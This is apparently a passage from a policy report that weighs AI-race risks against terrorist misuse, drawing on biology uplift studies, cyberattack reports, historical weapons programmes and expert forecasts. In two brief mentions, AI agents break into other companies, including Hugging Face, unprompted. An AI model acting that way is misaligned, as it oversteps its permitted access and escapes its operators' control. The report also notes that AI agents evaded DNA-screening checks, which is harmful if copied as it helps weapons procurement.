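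Malice and misjudgement call for different remedies. Laboratories that share their evidence and agree to wait for one another will catch many honest mistakes, but evidence that a model is dangerous would only encourage a terrorist. Counting a well-meaning laboratory's mistakes as risk from rogue actors would make terrorists look more dangerous than they are. Malice and misjudgement can still combine in one disaster if a laboratory publishes a model in good faith and a terrorist downloads it.

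### Whether AI helps beginners with biology

Researchers call the ability that AI adds to a person "uplift", and usually measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Three studies from 2026 are much larger than earlier ones or cover more kinds of task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on difficult biology problems that they solved on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated attack plans written by non-experts, which experts graded without knowing who had used AI.

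| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | AI did not materially improve biological, chemical or nuclear plans, but did improve radiological ones |

The laboratory trial is the most reassuring of the three and the easiest to read too much into. Its tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success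 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

Many readers concluded that the barrier was tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Participants seemed to agree, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 60 people with AI requested materials, but only 29 ended up with an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

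That figure probably overstates what beginners can do, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands. Even so, it suggests that the quality of the models was a good part of the barrier in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. Some evidence already points that way. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, internal studies by Britain's AI Security Institute found that beginners with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", though such studies are harder for outsiders to check than a registered trial.

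The computer-based study found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so people who learn to use them well could gain more. But most of the tasks required only multiple-choice or written answers, and none tested hands-on laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

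The study of attack plans asked participants to imagine a lone attacker with $7,500 or a nuclear smuggler with $75,000. Most plans aimed for at least 100 casualties; 100 is a ten-thousandth of the harm that this report counts as a catastrophe. The more sceptical of two expert panels gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average chance of 2.6 per cent of causing 100 casualties. The figure for radiological plans was 21 per cent, but a device that scatters radioactive material is poorly suited to killing a million people. Amazon, which developed the model, added safeguards and reported that a new test no longer showed the effect.

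Amazon's threshold also allowed fairly large increases in risk. An increase in the estimated chance of mass casualties counted as material only if it was at least 10 percentage points. A model could have tripled that chance, from 2 to 6 per cent, and still passed on that measure.

All these studies tested people with little training. A disgruntled biologist would already have the skills that the beginners lacked, and would notice more of a model's mistakes. Anthropic tested this in a written exercise with an earlier 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a biological catastrophe scenario with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, but even their best plans were not fully workable. No published laboratory trial has tested experienced people. There are fewer of them than beginners, but they would need much less help.

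By September 2026, Anthropic had judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) found that many older biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real attacks. If open models are, say, eight months behind, anyone could get something like Mythos 5.1 without safeguards around May 2027.

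More laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an epidemic proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They presumably thought that most attackers would still fail at something else, and that some outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who did not need the help. The same forecasters had overestimated how many beginners would finish the 2025 trial, so their estimate deserves some caution.

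### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Malicious people already use AI at scale in computer crime. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September (Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers combined AI agents with software that security testers had built for defence, and ran them on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers. This is good evidence that criminals will get models from the cheapest supplier and don't need to build their own.

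The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools a typical attacker could already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Both statements can be true, because criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

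On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Attacks on power or water supplies could kill people, which makes them more worrying than ordinary theft. But an intruder in a power company may belong to a ransomware gang, which needs its victims to survive and be able to pay. The intruder may also work for a government preparing for a future war, and governments fall outside the definition of a rogue actor.

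NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will very probably make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their basic goals. The autumn's attacks therefore show that AI spreads quickly among people who want money or secrets. They are much weaker evidence about people who want mass death, who are rarer and would find it hard to kill a million people through computers alone. Killing that many would probably require several essential services to fail at the same time and stay down for long periods.

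That limit may weaken too. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026) described a change that alters the risk for every organisation. If one person with a team of AI agents could carry out an attack that used to take a large intelligence agency, more people could attempt one, even if the number who wanted to did not grow.

### What still stands in an attacker's way

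An attacker usually has to overcome several obstacles in a row. Suppose a group needs a sound plan, the right materials, successful laboratory work and a release that nobody stops in time, and has a 10 per cent chance of completing each step if it has completed the previous ones. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000, the figure used earlier. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 40 per cent and of successful laboratory work to 20 per cent, the overall chance becomes 8 in 10,000. With 1,000 such groups, the yearly risk that at least one succeeds rises from 9.5 to 55 per cent. If governments then cut the chance of getting the materials from 10 to 1 per cent, the yearly risk would fall to 7.7 per cent, lower than it was before AI helped the groups.

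*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, similarly treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may raise all three at once. Because these factors multiply, several small improvements by an attacker are more dangerous than they look, but defenders can also reduce the risk a lot by strengthening one obstacle.

Materials are still the strongest obstacle to making nuclear weapons, because advice from AI can't supply plutonium. They are a weaker obstacle to making biological weapons. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert in tests that included evading such checks. Governments can require these checks and improve them, which would be easier than policing everyone who uses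 AI.

Hands-on skill is becoming less of a barrier, though nobody knows how quickly. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped run both the computer-based study and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, so the three sources are not independent.

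Automation could reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, refilled its supplies and fixed some of its faults, and it did not work with living cells. A terrorist could not easily set up such a laboratory, but might one day be able to order experiments from one run by someone else.

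Safeguards on closed models have a mixed record. In the computer-based study, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the safeguards of mid-2025. Companies have since added stronger filters, but these also block legitimate researchers. To reduce such mistakes, Anthropic cut its biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent in August 2026, while still barring work in areas like virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). This need not have made the model more dangerous. If 950 of every 1,000 blocked requests were harmless, a company could stop blocking 850 of those and still catch every dangerous one, provided its filters could tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Changes to a company's filters on its closed models do not affect open models.

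Defence is improving fastest in software. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in October. AI helps people repair software as well as attack it, and a repair can reach millions of computers within days. Vaccines take much longer. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December, so a faster design tool would have saved very little time.

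## What past state programmes and past non-state attacks show

Governments and small groups both tried to build weapons of mass destruction long before AI could help them. Their record partly tests the claim that competition is the greater danger, but it consists of a few famous cases, which can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat faded

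The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. According to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. In June of that year, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German bombs might fall in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be a priority.

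By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rule one out while any doubt remained. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November an Allied scientific mission reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Los Alamos laboratory, the only person Wellerstein names as having done so.

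Fear of a rival can therefore start a dangerous project that continues after the fear has gone. Groves's standard of proof made continuing easier, because intelligence cannot prove that a rival has nothing hidden. But the United States also had a separate reason to continue, because it was still at war with Japan. The two bombs it dropped killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Those deaths were deliberate, so they are not evidence that haste causes accidents.

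### The missile gap

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik's launch, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how that estimate shrank. In February 1960, the agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, with much better information, they put the actual number at 10 to 25, which was still somewhat high.

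The American analysts knew that Soviet test flights had gone well, but they could not see most of the possible missile sites. They reasoned that there might be bases they had no evidence of, and they assumed that the Soviet Union would build missiles quickly because it could. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome model and wait for a better one. British analysts with very similar information made more accurate estimates, so the Americans' assumptions were part of the problem.

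Interests may also have influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which operated America's long-range missiles, often gave higher estimates than the other agencies, and the Army often gave lower ones. In the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the Air Force's intelligence chief still expected about 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, when the agencies as a whole expected 75 to 125. One of his reasons was the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy. Soviet propaganda also exaggerated the country's missile strength, which helped frighten the United States into arming.

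John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes after taking office. Within months the gap turned out not to exist, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians explain partly as an attempt to make up for its inferiority in long-range missiles.

Of the Cold War cases, this comes closest to strategic panic, because a mistaken estimate made a real build-up larger. But Eisenhower had started the main programmes before Kennedy took office, and the CIA's review concludes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

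### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in April 1972, but its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their programme a few months earlier, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

People who have studied the programme disagree about how much suspicion of the United States contributed to this. Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that the Soviet side did not believe the Americans would be so foolish as to give up their weapons. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged such doubts through a deception campaign against Soviet intelligence that began in 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on false messages that the American programme was continuing in secret.

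Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, thought in 2012 that this campaign might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the campaign had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

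*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives six reasons for the programme's expansion, and several have little to do with fear. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for modern biology and knew that the party would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. The armed forces tended to copy any new Western technology, and they expected to keep the programme secret. The KGB told the programme's scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons, but Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known this was false.

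Suspicion therefore helped to justify the programme and perhaps to enlarge it, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause. The case fits poorly with the view that mutual fear causes races, because the Americans really had stopped. It is better evidence that verification matters. Britain's draft of the treaty had included inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them. Four Soviet officials visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, but their leader complained that the visit was superficial.

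The programme also had serious accidents. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released a cloud of anthrax spores. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the release to a miscommunication about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. At least 66 people died, some as far as 4 kilometres away, and animals fell ill up to 50 kilometres away (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016, *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*). The government blamed contaminated meat. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the true toll remains unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

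Anthrax rarely spreads from one person to another, which limited the harm. Smallpox does spread, and Zilinskas reports that it escaped from an open-air weapons test in the early 1970s. The wind carried the virus to a research ship, where it infected a scientist. The infection spread to 11 other people, 5 of whom died. In an unvaccinated population, an accident like that could have started a large epidemic.

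The Soviet Union had these plants and test sites partly because of its rivalry with the United States, but the filter was missing because of ordinary carelessness. Secrecy made the accident worse, because doctors treated the victims without knowing what had happened.

### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Fighter planes took off before officers established that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. A faulty computer chip caused similar false warnings in June 1980.

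On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more and reported the alert as false. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crews never received the message.

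A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take ten minutes. Each side kept missiles ready to launch at short notice because it feared losing them in a surprise attack. This is good evidence that mutual fear can leave very little time to correct a mistake.

It is harder to say how close the four alarms came to causing war. No leader ordered a launch, and Petrov could not have ordered one himself. If each alarm had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 4 per cent, rising to about 34 per cent if each had a 10 per cent chance. Peace was more likely than war in both cases, so the absence of war is only weak evidence about which figure is closer.

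Even at the lower figure, a 4 per cent chance of a war that killed 100 million people amounts to an expected loss of 4 million lives, far more than any terrorist attack in history has killed. This comparison is the strongest historical support for the claim that rational competitors are more dangerous than malicious groups, but it depends on a guess about the odds.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo expected an apocalyptic war and tried to kill large numbers of people. Bleek describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive found outside a state (*Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*). The cult had thousands of members, some with scientific training, and estimates of its wealth ran as high as $1 billion. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes a laboratory of 200 square metres with an electron microscope and two fermenters of about 2,000 litres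 each. In 1993 the cult's leader took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire, hoping to bring back the Ebola virus (*Aum Shinrikyo: once and future threat?*).

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed completely. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten unsuccessful attempts by the cult to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin in a city. The cult had grown a weakened strain of anthrax that vets use as a vaccine, as *Anthrax revisited* notes, and its liquid contained far too few spores. The spraying equipment also worked badly.

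The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). An earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto had killed eight. The Tokyo attack could have been much worse, but the sarin was impure because the cult expected a police raid and made it in a hurry. Members released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, explains in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes hands-on skill.

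The authorities did little to limit the harm. When the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters in 1993, neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell in a single day. The cult refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials found no obvious health risk from outside, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. Bleek adds that repeated failure did not discourage the cult. Aum's failure is therefore good evidence that money and malice are not enough to cause a biological catastrophe, but it gives little reason to think that governments can contain a group that has both.

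### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Sahl and colleagues report that the attack killed 5 people and made 17 ill. Some of the victims were postal workers.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* also attributes the letters to an employee of that laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before facing trial, and in 2011 an expert panel found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

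If the FBI was right, one skilled person carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which a rich cult had tried and failed to do. The harm was limited because there were only a few letters, anthrax rarely spreads between people, and thousands of people who might have breathed in spores took antibiotics. The sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible, since some letters named anthrax and others told the reader to take penicillin.

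The case is also partly evidence about the risk from state programmes, because a state had trained the suspect, paid for the laboratory and kept the bacteria there. Similarly, an employee of an AI company could misuse or leak a dangerous model. Safeguards aimed at outsiders would not stop an insider in either case.

### The difference in scale

| | People | Money | Output | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
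| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak | About $2 billion at the time | Three bombs by August 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 |
| Soviet biological programme | More than 60,000 | At least 1.5 billion roubles over 15 years for its civilian arm alone | Hundreds of tons of anthrax, dozens of tons of smallpox and plague | At least 66 at Sverdlovsk |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Thousands of members, few of them in the weapons work | Wealth of up to $1 billion | Impure sarin and harmless anthrax | 21 from sarin |
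| Anthrax letters | One, according to the FBI | An existing laboratory | A few grams of spores | 5 |

The Soviet figures for staff and stockpiles come from Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*. Kenneth Alibek was second-in-command of the programme's civilian arm until he defected, so he knew it well, but he may also have had reason to impress the country that took him in. Davis gives a similar staff estimate of at least 50,000 people in the civilian arm and another 15,000 in the military arm, and is also the source for the cost.

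A state can stockpile biological weapons without being able to deliver them to distant targets. Davis writes that Soviet plague warheads for intercontinental missiles were available before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads and judged that Soviet aircraft could not have delivered the weapons to the United States, apart from Alaska. But Europe and China were within range, so the programme could still have caused a catastrophe.

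The states could have killed millions and mostly held back, while the Aum cult wanted to kill on a huge scale but lacked the means. Which was more dangerous depends on how likely the states were to use their weapons or lose control of them, and how likely Aum was to learn how to kill on that scale.

### Whether arms races lead to war

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those (82 per cent) ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

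Critics soon objected that Wallace had divided the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so most of his 23 cases were not independent. In 1983, Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides ended in war, and that 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

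Later work partly restored the link. Susan Sample found in 1997 that build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to escalate, but her later research found little sign of this after the Second World War, possibly because of nuclear weapons. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison looked for arms races between rival states whether or not a dispute followed, to avoid counting only the races that ended badly. They found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely.

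It remains difficult to tell whether arms races cause wars or whether hostile states are more likely both to race and to fight. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of rival states, half are bitter enemies and half are only mildly hostile. The bitter pairs have a 40 per cent chance of war and the mild pairs a 5 per cent chance, whether they arm or not. If 40 of the bitter pairs and 10 of the mild ones have an arms race, on average 33 per cent of the racing pairs will go to war, compared with 12 per cent of the others, so racing appears to almost triple the risk even though it has no effect in this example.

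Researchers can compare pairs of states with similar histories of conflict, but they cannot measure hostility well, and governments arm most when they already expect a war. The studies therefore support only the modest conclusion that an arms race is a warning sign of war and probably adds some danger of its own. They cover only war, so they are not evidence about whether a race makes accidents or loss of control more likely.

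### How far these cases apply to AI

No race to develop a new technology has yet caused a global catastrophe. The closest case is the arms race before 1914, which may have helped cause the First World War and its well over 10 million deaths, though historians still disagree about how much it mattered. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. Those forecasts have so far been wrong, and *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back on them after about 25 years. Experts who feared the worst were mistaken about both the missile gap and terrorism, so both sides of the argument about AI have reason to be careful.

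If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so the fact that none has happened is poor evidence that the risk of extinction is low. This survivorship bias matters less for a catastrophe that kills a million people, or even a hundred million, because the survivors would remember it. For disasters of that size, the bigger problem is that a few decades with a handful of alarms provide too little evidence to reveal a risk of, say, half a per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through 80 years without a disaster is about 67 per cent.

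Competition between nuclear powers also became less dangerous in some ways. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,300. Satellites ended fears of a missile gap and later let each side count the other's missiles, which made arms control possible. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in the 1970s. He thinks China should want an AI agreement sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. That is plausible, but the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in the 1950s and chose to catch up first.

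Ferguson also notes the restraint the United States showed between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union to keep the monopoly, but the United States did not do so. One case cannot show that the next country with a monopoly would behave as well, but it counts against the idea that such a country will always attack.

Nuclear weapons differ from AI in ways that make their safety record less reassuring. They do nothing until someone launches them, and in all four false alarms people had a chance to decide against launching. Companies run AI agents continuously, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone deciding that they should. Governments keep nuclear weapons under guard, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Ferguson considers rivalry between states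 the most serious danger from AI, but he also wants companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public because he thinks criminals are certain to use them.

This access is the main reason to doubt that small groups will stay as harmless as they have been. Aum failed partly because it lacked knowledge, which AI can increasingly supply, and partly because it lacked practical skill, which AI is less certain to help with. AI agents might now do some of the research that once took thousands of Soviet scientists. But many of the Soviet programme's 60,000 people ran fermenters, built equipment or filled weapons, and software cannot replace all of them. A group trying to start an epidemic would not need to produce hundreds of tons of an agent, though, because a contagious disease spreads by itself.

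## How the two risks compare

We cannot tell from history which risk is greater now, because AI may change both how easily states lose control of what they build and how much a small group can do. Researchers have therefore asked experts and forecasters for estimates in several studies. The June 2026 survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to comparing the two risks directly.

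### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only risks within their own field, so 68 people rated competitive dynamics and 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might do by 2030. The highest level was catastrophe, which in this study includes losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths.

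The experts did this for two possible futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| | Competitive dynamics | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity from 1 to 5, business as usual | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
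| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | About 7% | About 12% |

These figures seem to count against the claim that competition is the larger danger. Weapons and cyberattacks have the higher chance of catastrophe in both futures. About 27 per cent of all the experts also included them among the three risks that worried them most, a higher share than for any other risk. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

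But the gap of 4.4 points is small for panels of this size. A rough calculation that treats the two panels as separate samples gives a range for the true gap from 12 points in the same direction to 3 points in the opposite direction.

The weapons category also covers much more than rogue actors, from lone attackers with ordinary AI tools to governments that build autonomous weapons. If governments account for more than about a fifth of the 21 per cent, the rest is lower than the figure for competition. Some of the governments' share arguably belongs under competition, since armies build such weapons partly because their rivals might.

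Financial losses probably account for part of both figures. One expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost the world far more than $20 billion a year, so total losses would pass the $100 billion mark within five years. An expert who reasons this way will give cyberattacks a high figure without expecting mass deaths. Competition can also cause huge losses, and another expert mentioned a financial meltdown set off by AI agents that all behave alike. The researchers did not ask experts to divide their figures by type of harm, so nobody can tell how much of either figure reflects deaths.

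The two categories overlap. If terrorists started an epidemic using a model stolen from a company that was rushing to compete, experts on competition and experts on weapons could both count it as an example of the risk they study. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls researchers' division of catastrophic AI risks fairly subjective.

Both figures may also be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. But the experts answered before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026 and before AI-assisted cyberattacks rose that autumn.

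### Forecasts that separate the causes

Other studies set a much higher threshold. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated the chance that various dangers would kill more than a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people, within a five-year period. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the organisers, the median superforecaster put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2.13 per cent for AI and 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens. AI experts put the risk from AI at 12 per cent.

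It is hard to know which group to believe about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, but three years of results are weak evidence of how accurate their eighty-year forecasts will be.

In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, five times their figure for engineered pathogens. The institute also asked who would be first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030. Superforecasters gave Russia 1 per cent, all states together roughly 2 per cent, and non-state actors 0.02 per cent. Some forecasters ruled out a nuclear catastrophe caused by terrorists, because such a catastrophe would probably take hundreds of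 bombs.

A ratio of about a hundred to one is strong evidence that states are more dangerous than rogue actors, but only for nuclear weapons. It is also evidence about rivalry between states in general, which would be dangerous even if nobody were racing to build AI.

The gap is probably much smaller for biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

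At 1.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 14 per cent. That figure includes epidemics caused by laboratory accidents and attacks by states, and 100,000 deaths is only a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophe. If one in five of these epidemics came from a small group and killed a million people, the risk from rogue actors would still be about 3 per cent over a decade.

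The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey about smaller disasters, defined as those causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected these to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. Most cyberattacks are also deliberate, and an error in a power station may have nothing to do with a race to build AI, so the survey seems to give only limited support to the claim about competition.

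In the same survey, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again using the threshold of a tenth of humanity, at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If competition accounted for the whole difference between slow and rapid progress, it would add 8 percentage points of risk. Its effect on speed alone probably adds less, because technical breakthroughs could bring rapid progress without a race.

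Few surveys have asked about war and misuse side by side. In a 2020 survey, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations estimated how likely different scenarios were to have caused an existential catastrophe from AI, assuming that one had happened. The median estimates for war and deliberate misuse were about the same, between 10 and 12.5 per cent. Misuse could include misuse by governments. The medians are also a poor guide because individual estimates varied so widely.

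AI models give much more similar answers than people do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the most likely main cause of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. Loss of control made up 88 per cent of the answers, a race 10 per cent and malicious use almost none. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgements, since the models probably repeat what people have written. Each answer also had to name a single cause, so a system that escaped because its developer was in a hurry could count as either loss of control or a race.

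### Why the shares need not add up

Even a perfect forecast of each kind of disaster would not show how much risk a government could remove. In a hypothetical case, the total risk of catastrophe is 13 per cent. Of this, 8 percentage points come from disasters that need only a race to build AI, such as a war over a rival's data centres. Another 3 come from disasters that need only a malicious actor, such as an attack by a biologist who would have succeeded without AI. The last 2 come from disasters that need both, such as an attack by a terrorist using a model that a company failed to protect because it was rushing.

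Ending the race would lower the risk by 10 points, and stopping every malicious actor would lower it by 5. Both figures include the mixed cases, as in the earlier example of ten catastrophes. Governments are unlikely to fully achieve either, so partial measures matter more.

| Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| End the race | 3% |
| Stop every malicious actor | 8% |
| Halve the danger from the race | 8% |
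| Stop nine in ten malicious actors | 8.5% |
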